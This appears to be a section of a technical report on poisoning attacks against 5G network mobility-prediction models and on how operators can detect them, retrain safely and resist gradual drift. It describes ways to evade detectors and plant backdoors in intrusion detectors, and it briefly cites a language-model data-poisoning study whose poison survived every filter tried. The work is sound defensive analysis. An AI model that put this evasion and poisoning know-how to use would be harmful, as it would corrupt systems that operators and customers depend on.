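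### Other evidence about a device

An operator can detect some adversarial devices by checking whether they appear to travel impossibly fast. It knows where its stations are, so it can divide the distance between two connections by the time between them. For example, connections five minutes apart at stations 40 kilometres apart imply a speed of 480 km/h. Some of the random jumps in the published attack would fail this check, but the attacker can avoid it by jumping only between neighbouring stations. If each jump goes to one of four neighbours at random, no model can predict the next station correctly more than a quarter of the time. With 100 phones, total accuracy would still fall to 56% or lower, compared with 46% in the worst case for random jumps.

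**Duplicate identities.** If two phones with the same identity are connected in two places at once, at least one of them is a clone. This never happens in the jump attack, because one phone switches off as the other connects. The clones may still be detectable by their phone models. 3GPP lists the device's model code among the data that the NWDAF collects, and an identity that alternates between two models every five minutes would be very odd. Two phones of the same model would pass this check, though their serial numbers would differ unless the attacker had altered them.

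Account age could help identify an attacker who buys devices in bulk, because the devices would appear as a batch of new accounts. It would be misleading if the attacker instead hijacked devices that their owners had used for years. Looking for a sudden change in an old account's behaviour would therefore be safer than trusting old accounts in general.

When people change their habits, many devices each contribute a few extra errors. In the calculation with 100 jumping phones, by contrast, 50 identities on a network of more than 10,000 would be responsible for 72% of all wrong predictions. Ranking devices by their number of errors takes very little work and finds such a group whatever movement pattern it uses.

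### Abnormal-behaviour analytics in the 3GPP standard

The 3GPP specification includes a service for this purpose. Another part of the core network can ask the NWDAF for "abnormal behaviour" analytics on one device, a group or all devices. In the Release 18 text, 3GPP says the aim is to find devices that someone has misused or hijacked. For mobility, it defines four exceptions:

- the device is in an unexpected location;
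- it "ping-pongs" between neighbouring cells;
- it wakes up unexpectedly;
- its radio link fails unexpectedly.

For each exception, the NWDAF returns a level, a number that rates how serious the behaviour is. It may also return the trend, the affected subscribers and an estimate of the share of devices affected. That share would help to separate a change in a few devices from a change in many. The part of the network that requested the analysis can set a threshold for the level. However, the standard does not specify how to calculate the level, so two operators could get very different results for the same device.

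Detecting a location exception depends on knowing where the device should be. The network can store a device's expected route or a note that it does not move. If a parking sensor recorded as stationary appears in another district, its location is clearly abnormal. An ordinary prepaid phone usually has no such record. The standard also suggests comparing a device with others of the same model. This should work better for sensors and bicycle locks than for popular phones, whose owners have little in common.

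A common, harmless cause of ping-ponging is signal fluctuation, which can make a stationary phone between two cells switch back and forth. 3GPP suggests counting the resulting registration updates within a set period, and fixing the problem by adjusting the device's registration area or improving its coverage. An attacker who jumps between neighbouring stations would produce much the same pattern, so the network might treat the attack as a reception problem.

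The NWDAF can also limit the extra signalling by collecting data on only a sample of devices. If it sampled one device in ten, the sample would include about five of the 50 jumping identities. That might be enough to reveal an attack, but the operator would still have to find the other 45 or so before retraining the model.

### A festival, a railway and a bicycle fleet

Al Atiiq and colleagues exclude large-crowd events from their study, so their results do not show how k-means would treat a festival. During a festival, thousands of people spend a day or two somewhere they rarely go, stay unusually long and leave together. The model's accuracy falls, and every drift detector should raise an alarm.

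Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, in *Online Approach for Proactive Scaling of Mobile Core Network Functions*, found a similar effect in real traffic records from Milan. They trained one model on November's data and left it unchanged, while another kept learning from each new reading. When activity dropped during the festivities at the end of December, the fixed model kept predicting too much traffic, and the updated one followed the real level much more closely. A mobility model that adapted this quickly would presumably adapt just as quickly to an attacker's records.

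A new railway line changes habits permanently, so the operator needs the new data, but some of that data looks suspicious. Trains keep to a timetable, so passengers' stays at each station along the route are short and regular. All the phones in a carriage also follow the same path at the same time, much like the bundle of phones that one person carries in the Google Maps attack.

A fleet of shared bicycles is probably the hardest case. A company may activate a thousand new accounts on the same day, all with the same model of tracker. The bicycles are in use at all hours and go wherever their riders like. At night, a van may carry dozens of them across the city together. Shared bicycles are also easy to hijack. Comparing each bicycle with the rest of the fleet would expose the hijacked ones if there were only a few, but not if the attacker controlled the whole fleet.

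The entries in this table come from reasoning about each case and are not measurements.

| Sign | Jump attack | Festival | New railway line | New bicycle fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift alarm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Impossible speeds | often | no | no | no |
| Very regular stays | yes | no | yes | no |
| Many new accounts at once | only if the attacker bought them | some, from visitors | no | yes |
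| A few devices cause most errors | yes | no | no | possibly |
| Model should learn from the records | no | probably not | yes | yes, perhaps in a separate model |

Impossible speed is the only sign in the table that none of the innocent cases share, and an attacker can avoid it by making devices jump only between neighbouring stations. The last row separates the festival from the railway, although neither involves an attacker. An operator that retrained on data from a festival weekend would teach the model movements that may not recur for a year. The operator can often wait a week to see whether a change lasts, but an attacker can also keep phones running that long.

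### Half of the flagged devices would be customers

Suppose an operator has a very good detector. It catches 99% of adversarial devices and wrongly flags only 1% of legitimate ones. With 100 adversarial devices among 10,000 legitimate ones, it flags 99 of the former and 100 of the latter, so half of the devices it excludes belong to real customers. In general, the share of flagged devices that are really adversarial is

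$$\frac{d\,t}{d\,t + f}$$

where *d* is the device share, *t* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. When *d* is 1%, even a small *f* matters.

| Adversarial devices | False-alarm rate | Adversarial devices flagged | Customers flagged | Share of flagged that are adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 50 | 1% | about 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 100 | 1% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
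| 100 | 0.1% | 99 | 10 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 990 | 100 | 91% |

The row with 50 devices corresponds to the published jump attack, which used 50 identities. The row with none represents most days on most networks. If the detector ran daily and its errors were independent from day to day, it would flag about a quarter of all customers at least once a month.

The harm from these errors depends on what the operator does with a flagged device. Leaving 1% of customers out of one training set does much less harm than disconnecting them, although it does more if the same kind of customer is always missing. The 100 customers would probably not be a random sample, because couriers, taxi drivers and night workers look more like the attacker's phones than office workers do.

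Combining several signs can help. If two tests each had a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, only about one of the 10,000 customers would fail both, while the pair would still catch 98 of the 100 adversarial devices. But their errors often share a cause. A bicycle that fails the test for new accounts is likely to fail the test for high activity too, so the real benefit would be smaller.

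Operators also rarely learn whether a flagged device was adversarial. In fraud detection, correct labels often arrive late, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that poisoned data can enter retraining before anyone discovers it. The operator of a mobility model soon learns where a device went, but the movement data may never show whether the device was adversarial. This makes it hard for an operator to measure its detector's false-alarm rate.

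### Detectors against an attacker who adapts

All of these figures assume an attacker who does not respond to the detector. In *SAGE-5GC* (2026), Manca, Scano and colleagues tested attackers who do. They used attacks on the control messages that 5G core functions exchange to manage data sessions, so their results concern signalling, not movement. They trained 12 single detectors on normal traffic and combined some of them into four larger ones. The combined detectors were nearly perfect against fixed attacks.

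The researchers then let the attacker see the detector's score and alter only the message fields that could change without breaking the attack. One random change per message got nothing past any of the four combined detectors. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the best variants and recombines them, had up to 100 tries per message and got 98.4% of the attack messages past three of the detectors and 100% past the fourth. Rescaling the inputs to reduce the effect of extreme values helped two of the four, but the attacker still got about half of the messages past them.

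Seven of the 12 single detectors resisted completely after rescaling, but most were poor to begin with. One had a good overall score but caught only one of the five attack types, the flood attack, which made up 95% of all attack messages. Only one of the seven caught every type, and it flagged 32% of normal messages as attacks, which would mean 3,200 customers in the example above.

The attacker of the mobility model in the Lund studies does not see a detector's score, so it would adapt more slowly. However, an operator that blocked flagged devices would reveal each decision to the attacker. It could hide these decisions by leaving the devices connected and only dropping their records from the training set. Manca and colleagues also note that they altered the extracted features and did not replay complete messages on a network, so a real attacker might find some of the changes harder to make.

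### Could an attacker imitate customers perfectly?

If an attacker's devices behaved exactly like customers, no test of the data could find them. *Breaking Boundaries*, the study of poisoned traffic forecasts, cites a theoretical result that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. For movement records, the argument is simpler. Let δ be the largest difference, over all possible sets of events, between the chance that a legitimate event falls in the set and the chance that an adversarial one does. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. It is 0 for a perfect imitation and 1 if the two never overlap. Any detector that judges one event at a time divides events into two sets, flagged and not flagged, so

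$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} \le \delta$$

If an adversarial device imitates a real change in behaviour perfectly, the detector can do no better than flag devices at random. With δ = 0.1 and a 1% false-alarm rate, it can catch at most 11% of adversarial events.

Such an attacker must give up most of the attack's effect. The limit δ applies to any set of events, including those the model predicts correctly, so the model's accuracy on adversarial events can differ from its accuracy on legitimate ones by at most δ. If a share *w* of the events is adversarial, the mix can lower total accuracy by at most *w*δ. With δ = 0.1, a 39% share could lower it by at most 3.9 points. The operator can also judge a device on its whole history, and a small difference in each event can add up to a clear one over hundreds of events.

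This is a good argument, but it has two weaknesses. One is that it compares the attacker with customers as a whole and ignores the groups they belong to. An attacker could imitate street vendors so well that no test could tell any single device from a real vendor's, and still change the mix of groups. A thousand imitation vendors would lower the commuters' score to about 62%, exactly as a thousand real ones would. This fall is smaller than the one 100 jumping phones cause, and it takes ten times as many identities as the attacker had phones, but it is still large. Any detector strict enough to prevent it would also exclude the real vendors.

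The argument also covers only a model that is already trained. Data that looks harmless can still change what a model learns. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues poisoned training data for language models, and the attack survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. They report that they could not filter out the poison even when they used exact knowledge of how they had placed it. This is consistent with the theory, because δ describes the best possible test, which nobody may have found. A mobility table with some twenty columns has far fewer places to hide a signal than a body of text, so the result may not carry over. An attacker could also shift the data gradually over several retrainings, so that no single training set looked unusual.

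When movement data is not enough to distinguish adversarial devices from a real change in behaviour, the operator needs other evidence. It can check who bought the SIM cards, ask a bicycle company whether it recognises the devices, or send someone to the two stations that a phone appears to be jumping between. This is slow, but an operator facing the published attack would have only about 50 identities to check after ranking devices by their errors.

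## What happens when the model is retrained on the mixed data

An operator that cannot separate adversarial devices from its customers will train its next model on the records of both. Al Atiiq, Gehrmann and colleagues simulated this case in *AutoML in the Face of Adversity* (2024). Accuracy was low or erratic when the operator ran a new AutoML search on the mixed data, but stayed high when it kept an algorithm that a long search had chosen before the attack and only retrained it. They therefore advise operators to put their effort into the initial search.

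This is sensible advice on how to retrain, but the study cannot show whether the operator should have retrained at all, because it did not compare the retrained models with one left unchanged.

### Strategies A, B1 and B2

Al Atiiq's dissertation describes the same five-day simulation of commuters as in the first study, but with 50 to 1,000 adversarial devices, in steps of 50, all using the two-device jump attack. The strategies differed in how long the operator searched for an algorithm and whether the operator repeated the search.

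| Strategy | Before the attack | At retraining, on the mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| A (reselection) | six-minute AutoML search | a new six-minute search |
| B1 (refitting after a short search) | six-minute search | same algorithm and settings, trained again |
| B2 (refitting after a long search) | 60-minute search | same algorithm and settings, trained again |

When the researchers tried searches of one to ten minutes on clean data, accuracy levelled off at six minutes. They set the long search at 60 minutes, ten times as long.

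The experiment used three AutoML tools to retrain the model under every strategy. Auto-sklearn uses earlier results to choose which settings to try next, AutoGluon trains a preset collection of models and combines their predictions, and FLAML favours trials that need little computation. With five retrainings at each of 20 attack sizes, this produced 900 retrained models.

An operator would probably use Strategy A by default, and it requires the least expertise. *Enabling AutoML for Zero-Touch Network Security* (Yang, El Rajab and colleagues, 2025) presents automated model selection and updating as a remedy for drift in networks that manage themselves.

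Strategy B's name, "retaining the initial model", is easy to misread because the operator retains only the type of model and its settings, for example a random forest with a certain number of trees of a certain depth. The operator discards the old trees and grows new ones from the newest records, including the attacker's. Both B1 and B2 therefore train on poisoned data, as A does.

### Results with each tool

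| Tool | A | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAML | slight decline as adversarial devices increased, large differences between runs | steady | steady, highest of the three |
| Auto-sklearn | marked decline, large differences between runs | steady | steady, highest of the three |
| AutoGluon | steady at about 42% | steady but poor | steady, highest of the three |

Al Atiiq attributes the large differences under strategy A to chance in the search. Each run may start from a different random state, and the tools decide partly at random which models to explore further. Al Atiiq attributes the B2 result to a longer search, which tries more algorithms and tunes each one better.

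AutoGluon's results are puzzling because the three tools had reached about the same accuracy on clean data after six minutes, yet with the same six minutes AutoGluon did badly in both A and B1, even with the fewest adversarial devices. Al Atiiq calls its B1 accuracy "worse than random guessing". Taken literally, that would mean below 10% with just ten stations to choose from, and lower still because the prediction must also get the length of stay right. No usable model here could be that inaccurate, so the phrase probably means below 50%.

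Al Atiiq and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025, adding movement data from the ONE simulation framework to the data from Ericsson's simulator. Rerunning the AutoML search at every retraining was again vulnerable to poisoning and gave highly variable accuracy, while a single well-chosen model was more stable. They had thought AutoML might help by adapting the model to the attacker's patterns. The second simulator makes it less likely that the finding is specific to Ericsson's software, although neither data source contains real customers.

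### Which events did the test count?

The 2024 study defines accuracy over all events, which would include the attacker's, but its stated aim is to protect accuracy for legitimate users. It does not specify which events it scored on the fifth day, so the steady curves could show accuracy on all events or only on those of legitimate users.

The curves may indicate whether the test counts every event. Suppose that legitimate accuracy stays at 75.2% throughout and that jumping phones produce events at the rate seen in the first study. If the test does count every event, total accuracy must change as the attack grows, unless the model predicts the attacker's devices about as well as customers' devices.

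| What the test counts | 50 adversarial devices | 1,000 adversarial devices |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate events only | 75% | 75% |
| All events, model never predicts a jump correctly | 57% | 10% |
| All events, model predicts 95% of jumps correctly | 80% | 92% |

B1 and B2 stayed steady across this range, so the researchers most likely scored only legitimate events. If so, Auto-sklearn's decline under strategy A was real harm to customers.

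The last two rows cover two interpretations of the jump attack. Al Atiiq writes that the attacker picks stations at random, but also that both phones in a pair stay where they are. If the attacker picks only once, at the start, the shared identity alternates between two stations, with stays of equal length. A retrained model could learn this pattern almost perfectly, because the next station is always the one before the current one. If the phones connect to a new random station each time, retraining won't help.

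### What the design can separate

A and B1 use the same search time and the same mixed data, so comparing them should isolate the effect of searching again. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the researchers searched once for B1 and trained the chosen algorithm five times, whereas they ran a new search each time for A. Part of B1's steadiness therefore comes from having only one search. Five independent initial searches for B1 might also have shown a wide spread.

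The same applies to B2, which rests on a single 60-minute search for each tool. B2 beat B1 with all three tools, but that would happen by chance one time in eight if search time made no difference. B2's lead over A is harder to interpret, because B2 avoided the new search and also had ten times as long for the original one. Nobody tried A with 60 minutes. Al Atiiq suggests that future work find out how much time A would need.

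The curves also start at 50 jumping phones, which already supply about 24% of events if they are as active as in the first study, so any harm done by a smaller attack would not appear as a slope. A model could lose 30 points between no attack and 50 phones and then look steady, which may be what happened to AutoGluon.

The study has two larger gaps. It doesn't test an *untouched* model, one left in service without retraining, and its legitimate commuters never change their habits. Because those habits stay the same and the attack does not affect a fixed model's predictions for legitimate devices, an untouched model would have kept its accuracy for customers. Retraining could at best have matched that accuracy.

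Al Atiiq acknowledges part of this. Because B2 fixes the algorithm and settings, it may adapt poorly as real habits change, and accuracy could slowly decline. Al Atiiq suggests occasionally running a new search on carefully filtered data, but did not test filtering either.

The researchers also suggest that a robust enough model would make separate anomaly detection unnecessary for this type of attack. Their evidence is too narrow to support this, since it comes from one movement pattern and a population of commuters, the most predictable group in their simulations.

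### How a new search can favour the attacker

Besides chance, the way an AutoML tool chooses an algorithm may help explain why strategy A did badly. The tool trains many candidates, scores them on records it has set aside, and keeps the one with the best score. If those records come from the mixed data, the attacker's records affect the choice of algorithm as well as its training.

Take two invented candidates. One is right on 75% of legitimate events and 60% of adversarial ones. The other manages 65% and 95%. On clean data the tool picks the candidate that serves customers better. With a share *w* of adversarial events in the scoring data, it switches to the other when

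$$0.65(1-w) + 0.95w > 0.75(1-w) + 0.60w$$

This happens once *w* exceeds about 22%, and 50 jumping phones would be enough to reach that level. Under B1 and B2, the algorithm was chosen before the attack, so the attacker had no influence on the choice. The Lund studies do not report which algorithms came out of the later searches, so this explanation is untested.

Older work on poisoning gives the opposite advice. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021) found that a fixed regularisation penalty, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, reduced accuracy if it was too strong and robustness if it was too weak. The best penalty could be stronger for larger attacks. The paper concludes that organisations that train on potentially untrustworthy data should adjust such settings regularly.

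The two recommendations are compatible if the operator adjusts the settings using data it trusts. Strategy A, in effect, scored its candidates on the suspect data. A version of A that trained on the mixed records but scored its candidates on known customers might do much better, though none of the Lund studies tested this.

### Why decision trees might confine the damage

B2 stayed accurate even though the attacker may have been supplying most of the training records. One possible explanation is that the chosen algorithms were combinations of decision trees, as in the first study, and that trees can keep the attacker's records separate from the rest.

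A decision tree sorts each record using a series of yes-or-no questions about its columns, such as whether the previous stay was shorter than six minutes. It then predicts the most common outcome among the training records in the same final group, called a leaf. A jumping identity has four previous stays of five minutes each, which hardly any commuter has, so one or two questions separate nearly all the attacker's records from the customers'. The customers' leaves contain the same records as before, and the predictions there barely change.

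The subscriber identity is also a column, so a tree could isolate the cloned identities directly. If the software treats the identity as a quantity, the tree needs two splits to isolate one identity, and up to 100 to isolate 50 scattered among the customers. If the software treats identities as categories, one split could separate them all. The model probably relies more on the stay history than on the identity.

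The separation could fail in several ways:

- A tool may cap the number of rows it trains on. With 1,000 jumping phones, a random sample of 50,000 rows would contain only about 6,700 legitimate ones.
- Customers with several short stays in a row, such as train passengers, would end up in the attacker's branch and receive predictions based on the jumping phones.
- An attacker that copies a commuter's history would share the commuter's leaves on purpose. A leaf with 20 legitimate records changes its prediction once the attacker adds 21 with the same wrong destination.

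The researchers could check this by refitting the same algorithm with and without the identity and stay-history columns, scoring only legitimate devices, and repeating the test with a model that has no branches, such as logistic regression.

### Intrusion detectors retrained on poisoned data

Several studies from 2026 retrained intrusion detectors, which classify network traffic as harmless or as an attack, on corrupted data. Many used label flipping, in which the attacker gives training records the wrong class. A jumping phone's records, by contrast, are accurate, because the identity did connect where they show. Attacks on labels should therefore do more damage than the same volume of staged movement.

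*Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest support for the tree hypothesis. They retrained four kinds of model on three datasets of traffic from connected devices, using four types of poisoning. Random forest and gradient boosting, both built from trees, were more robust than logistic regression and neural networks. Label flipping cut accuracy by up to 40%, and even the tree models did noticeably worse when the labels were wrong. Wulnye and colleagues do not specify whether they scored the models on clean records, so some of the loss could come from wrong labels in the test data.

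Tree-based models are not always robust to mislabeled training data, however. Nwokoye and colleagues tested five tree-based learners. With 40% of the training labels flipped, one ensemble's accuracy fell from 90% to 19% and another's from 94% to 29%, while an adaptive random forest's fell only from 94% to 84%.

Two single trees stayed at exactly 94.2% accuracy, almost certainly because they had learned nothing and assigned every record to the same class. A model that does this when the class makes up 94.2% of the data has a precision of 0.942 squared, or 0.887, and theirs was 0.888. When all the labels were flipped, they scored 5.8%, the share of the data outside that class. A steady accuracy curve can therefore come from a model that ignores its inputs, which may also explain AutoGluon's steady 42% in the Lund study.

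The best models on clean data are not always the safest to refit, contrary to another assumption behind B2. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 detectors on records from a water treatment testbed, with attack records mixed into the supposedly normal training data. They scored the detectors on clean test data with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed attacks and false alarms. Three of the five best detectors on clean data lost more than 0.64 in their worst case, while Isolation Forest, which had the second-lowest score on clean data at 0.733, lost nothing.

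The best detector on clean data was a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal sequences. Ozbek and colleagues chose its settings partly by testing candidates on data contaminated with attack records that resembled normal ones. Its score still fell from 0.88 to 0.44 when they added randomly chosen attack records equal to 1% of the training set. A long initial search would be more reassuring if the operator also tested the best candidates against several kinds of simulated attack.

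Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, studied a detector that mixes stored old records into each update so that it does not forget earlier attacks. They assumed an attacker could alter those records. Flipping every stored label reduced accuracy from 99.95% to 0.5%, about what the detector scored with no stored records. Any operator would notice that drop, but poisoning can also leave the overall score almost intact.

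They then planted a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes the model misclassify any input carrying a particular pattern. The pattern was in the timing between packets, and the stored records that carried it had the label "benign". Accuracy stayed at 99.9% when the store held 1% of past records, and at 97.8% when it held 10%. Meanwhile, between 95% and 100% of attack traffic with the pattern passed as harmless. (Three of their nine estimates came out above 100%, which they trace to the way they counted, and this range leaves those out.)

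Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, implanted backdoors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data, while performance on clean inputs stayed close to normal. That share of the simulated commuters' 110,811 events would be about one event. The Lund studies did not test a backdoor in a mobility model, and a table of stations and times may offer fewer places to hide one. Even so, the result makes the share of adversarial devices a poor measure of how much harm is possible.

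### How the score can recover while customers lose

The jump attack needs no backdoor to mislead an operator that watches only total accuracy. Suppose 100 jumping phones supply 39% of events and have pulled the score down to 46%. The operator retrains on everything. The new model learns the attacker's pattern and predicts 95% of its events correctly, while accuracy for legitimate devices slips from 75.2% to 70%. The total is now

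$$0.61 \times 0.70 + 0.39 \times 0.95 \approx 0.80$$

Retraining raises the score from 46% to 80%, higher than before the attack, but customers get worse predictions than the old model gave them. Over the five simulated days, the new model gets about 5,800 more of their events wrong, or roughly 1,150 a day. The network also prepares resources for the jumping phones more efficiently than before.

These accuracies are invented, but 95% is plausible if each cloned identity alternates between two fixed stations. The table shows how far accuracy on legitimate events could fall before the operator saw total accuracy drop below 75.2%, its level before the attack, if the model predicts 95% of adversarial events.

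| Adversarial devices | Legitimate accuracy that still gives a total of 75.2% |
|---|---|
| 50 | 69% |
| 100 | 62% |
| 200 | 50% |
| 500 | 12% |
| about 590 | 0% |

With 590 adversarial phones, the model could be wrong about every customer and the score would still look normal. Busier customers would make these figures less extreme. The operator does have one warning sign in the example, because the score rises above its previous best during the attack, which rarely happens with a mobility model.

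### An acceptance test before deployment

An operator can avoid this by testing every new model on devices it knows to be legitimate. A *trusted panel* could consist of 1,000 volunteers, including staff and long-standing customers whose identity the operator has checked in person. Using volunteers also makes consent easy to obtain. The panel should include couriers, train passengers and night workers as well as office workers, because a filter is most likely to remove these customers.

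Checking the panel's members is essential because 1,000 identities drawn at random from a network under the 100-phone attack would include about five jumping ones. Those five would generate about 39% of the panel's events, the same share as on the whole network. Averaging by device would limit the effect of any that the check missed.

The test compares three versions of the model:

1. The untouched version is the model now in service.
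2. The refitted version uses the same algorithm and settings, trained on all the newer records.
3. The filtered version also uses the same algorithm and settings, trained on the newer records without the devices that the detector flagged.

The operator scores all three versions on the same panel events, taken from days after the last training record. Until the training data ends, it should treat panel members like every other customer, including running the detector on them. If it exempted them, the filtered version would look better on the panel than it is for customers whose records the detector wrongly removed. Because every panel member is legitimate, the proportion flagged also gives an estimate of the detector's false-alarm rate, which is otherwise hard to measure.

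The scores in the next table are invented to show how the operator would read the result.

| Situation | Untouched | Refitted | Filtered | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, habits unchanged | 75% | 70% | 74% | keep the deployed model |
| Habits changed, no attack | 62% | 74% | 73% | deploy the refitted model |
| Habits changed during an attack | 62% | 67% | 73% | deploy the filtered model |
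| Detector removed passengers on a new railway | 62% | 74% | 64% | deploy the refitted model and correct the detector |

A small difference in accuracy between two versions of the model may be due to chance. A thousand commuters produce about 2,000 events a day. If exactly one version is right on 15% of those events, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is roughly 1.7 points either way. One day of data is more than enough to detect a fall from 75% to 70%, but detecting a one-point fall would take about 6,000 events, or three days. Successive events from one phone resemble each other, so the true margins are somewhat wider.

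The operator can also run a new AutoML search and add the resulting model as a fourth version. The search should select a model using a separate group of trusted devices. If it tested hundreds of candidates on the panel itself, its choice would depend partly on which one happened to fit those 1,000 people.

The operator should also break the scores down by district and type of customer, because an average can hide serious harm to a small group. Even then, the panel would not reveal a backdoor, since no volunteer's phone would carry the trigger.

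A panel of established customers would also not show how well a model predicts new ones. If a bicycle company connected a thousand bicycles, the original model might predict them very badly and still outscore the retrained model on the panel. The operator could ask the company to vouch for a few dozen bicycles, check that they are where the company believes they are, and add them to the panel.

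## Attacks that last over many retraining rounds

The Lund studies retrain the mobility model once, on records from a single attack. A real operator would retrain many times, and would usually filter each new training set with a detector that learned what is normal from earlier records. If a few adversarial records pass the filter, the next detector learns from them as examples of normal behavior and may let a few more through. An attacker could gradually reach a result that would have set off an alarm if attempted in one step.

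Nobody at Lund tested attacks that last over many retraining rounds, so the evidence comes from other regularly retrained systems. It includes experiments on detectors of network attacks and bank fraud, and mathematical limits on how much an attacker can achieve.

### The boiling frog attack

In the classic experiment, reported in *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues poisoned a detector that monitors a backbone network for denial-of-service attacks, which are floods of traffic that overwhelm a target. Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), gives the results in detail.

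The network was Abilene, an American backbone with 12 nodes. Traffic on its links tends to rise and fall together. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which traffic varied most. It treated variation along those directions as normal and raised an alarm when a measurement lay too far from them.

An attacker who plans to flood a particular route can first send extra traffic, or *chaff*, along it in widely varying amounts. PCA treats the directions of greatest variation as normal, so the chaff shifts those directions toward this route and the later flood stands out less. The detector missed 3.67% of floods when trained on clean data. It missed 28% after an attacker who saw only their own link raised average traffic by 10% for one week, and 50% after a one-week rise of about 18%.

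The slower version, which the researchers named Boiling Frog after the folk tale, works as follows:

1. The operator trains the detector on a clean week.
2. During the next week, the attacker adds a little chaff.
3. The operator deletes every time window that the detector flagged and retrains on the rest.
4. The attacker adds more chaff and the cycle repeats, until the attacker stops the chaff and launches the flood.

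| Weekly growth | Floods missed by the PCA detector | Floods missed by the robust detector, ANTIDOTE |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | rises slowly over many weeks | below 20% after ten weeks |
| 2% | over 50% after ten weeks | below 20% after ten weeks |
| 5% | 50% after three weeks | peaks within a few weeks, then falls |
| 15% | over 70% after three weeks | peaks within a few weeks, then falls |

Deleting the flagged data hardly helped. At the three slower growth rates, the PCA detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff each week. At 15% growth it rejected much more at first, but after a month it had trained on so much chaff that its rejection rate fell to about 5% too.

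Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, had already reported the 50% result for three weeks of 5% growth. They also found that using more principal components did not protect the detector.

The thesis contrasts the 18% rise needed in a single week with the slow attack's 5% weekly growth, but three 5% increases compound to about 16%, so the slow attack saves little traffic. Its advantage is that no single week shows a large jump. The two figures also come from different data, since the single-week test used real Abilene traffic and the slow attack used simulated traffic with no long-term trend. Nelson explains that the real traffic changed so much over six months that the PCA detector often did badly without any attacker. The detector therefore failed against the slow attack even though the simulated conditions were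 close to ideal for it.

### Why the robust version resisted

PCA measures variation by the standard deviation, which a few extreme values can inflate. ANTIDOTE replaces it with the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the readings from their median. For the readings 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If the last reading becomes 50, the standard deviation rises to 17, while the median absolute deviation stays at 1. ANTIDOTE also uses a different rule for setting the alarm threshold.

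ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as the original detector on clean traffic, and it missed roughly half as many floods when the attacker poisoned a single week. Against the slow attack at 5% and 15% growth, it rejected more chaff as the amount increased, and the attack became less effective after a few weeks. At 1% and 2% growth, it kept rejecting about 9% of the chaff, and its miss rate rose slowly before apparently levelling off.

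A median resists extreme values only while they make up less than half of the data. A median over events would therefore fail once the simulated network had about 155 jumping phones, but in a median over devices those phones would be fewer than 80 identities among 10,000.

### How far an attacker can drag a moving average

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated the limits of a slow attack for a simpler detector. It keeps a centre *c* and a fixed radius *r*, accepts any record within *r* of the centre, and flags the rest. Each accepted record *x* then moves the centre slightly toward itself:

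$$c_{\text{new}} = c + \frac{1}{n}(x - c)$$

The larger *n* is, the more slowly the centre follows recent data. The attacker wants the detector to accept a target outside the circle. The best strategy is to place every record on the edge of the circle, in the direction of the target. Each record then moves the centre by *r*/*n*.

If the attacker supplies all the records, a detector with a fixed memory is very easy to shift. A detector that never discards old data is much harder to shift, because each new record has less influence than the one before. The table gives the number of adversarial records the attacker needs.

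| Distance the centre moves | Fixed memory of *n* records | Detector that never forgets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | *n* | at least 1.7*n* |
| 2 radii | 2*n* | at least 6.4*n* |
| 3 radii | 3*n* | at least 19*n* |

An operator cannot simply choose never to forget, because the model would then adapt more and more slowly to real changes in habits.

In practice legitimate records keep arriving as well, and they pull the centre back. Let *v* be the attacker's share of the records and *D* the centre's displacement, measured in radii. On average, an adversarial record pushes the centre forward by 1/*n* and a legitimate one pulls it back by *D*/*n*. The two effects balance when

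$$v = (1-v)\,D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D = \frac{v}{1-v}$$

The expected displacement approaches this value but never exceeds it, however long the attack lasts. With 10% of the records, the attacker can move the centre by 0.11 radii, and 90% of that movement takes about 2.6*n* records. With 50%, the limit is one full radius. A target is safe, on average, if it lies more than 1 + *v*/(1−*v*) radii from the original centre, which is 1.11 radii in the first case and 2 in the second. (Kloft and Laskov's own sentence on when the attack fails has the inequality reversed, which would make the nearest targets the safe ones.)

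The result depends on several conditions:

- The detector starts from clean data, and its radius never changes.
- Legitimate records come from one unchanging distribution, centred on the starting point.
- The detector accepts every legitimate record, even after the centre has moved.
- The limit applies to the average displacement. Single runs scatter around it, and the scatter is smaller when *n* is large.

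The third condition cannot hold in the 50% case. If legitimate records are spread symmetrically around the old centre, at least half of them fall outside a circle whose centre has moved by a full radius. The detector would reject them, they would stop pulling the centre back, and the attacker would move it further. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard that restores a safe earlier state whenever the detector rejects more than a share α of legitimate records. The limit becomes

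$$\frac{v + \alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}$$

For *v* = 10% and α = 1%, this gives 0.12 radii, barely more than before. But to use the safeguard, an operator has to know which rejected records were legitimate.

The assumption that habits never change is the hardest to accept for mobility data. If customers' habits change, the centre shifts with them, and the formula no longer limits how far the centre can move from its starting point.

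The analysis still helps in deciding whether a detector should average over events or identities. If each event counts once, 100 jumping phones supply 39% of the data and could shift the average by up to 0.64 radii. If each identity counts once, the same phones supply 0.5% of the data and could shift it by up to 0.005 radii.

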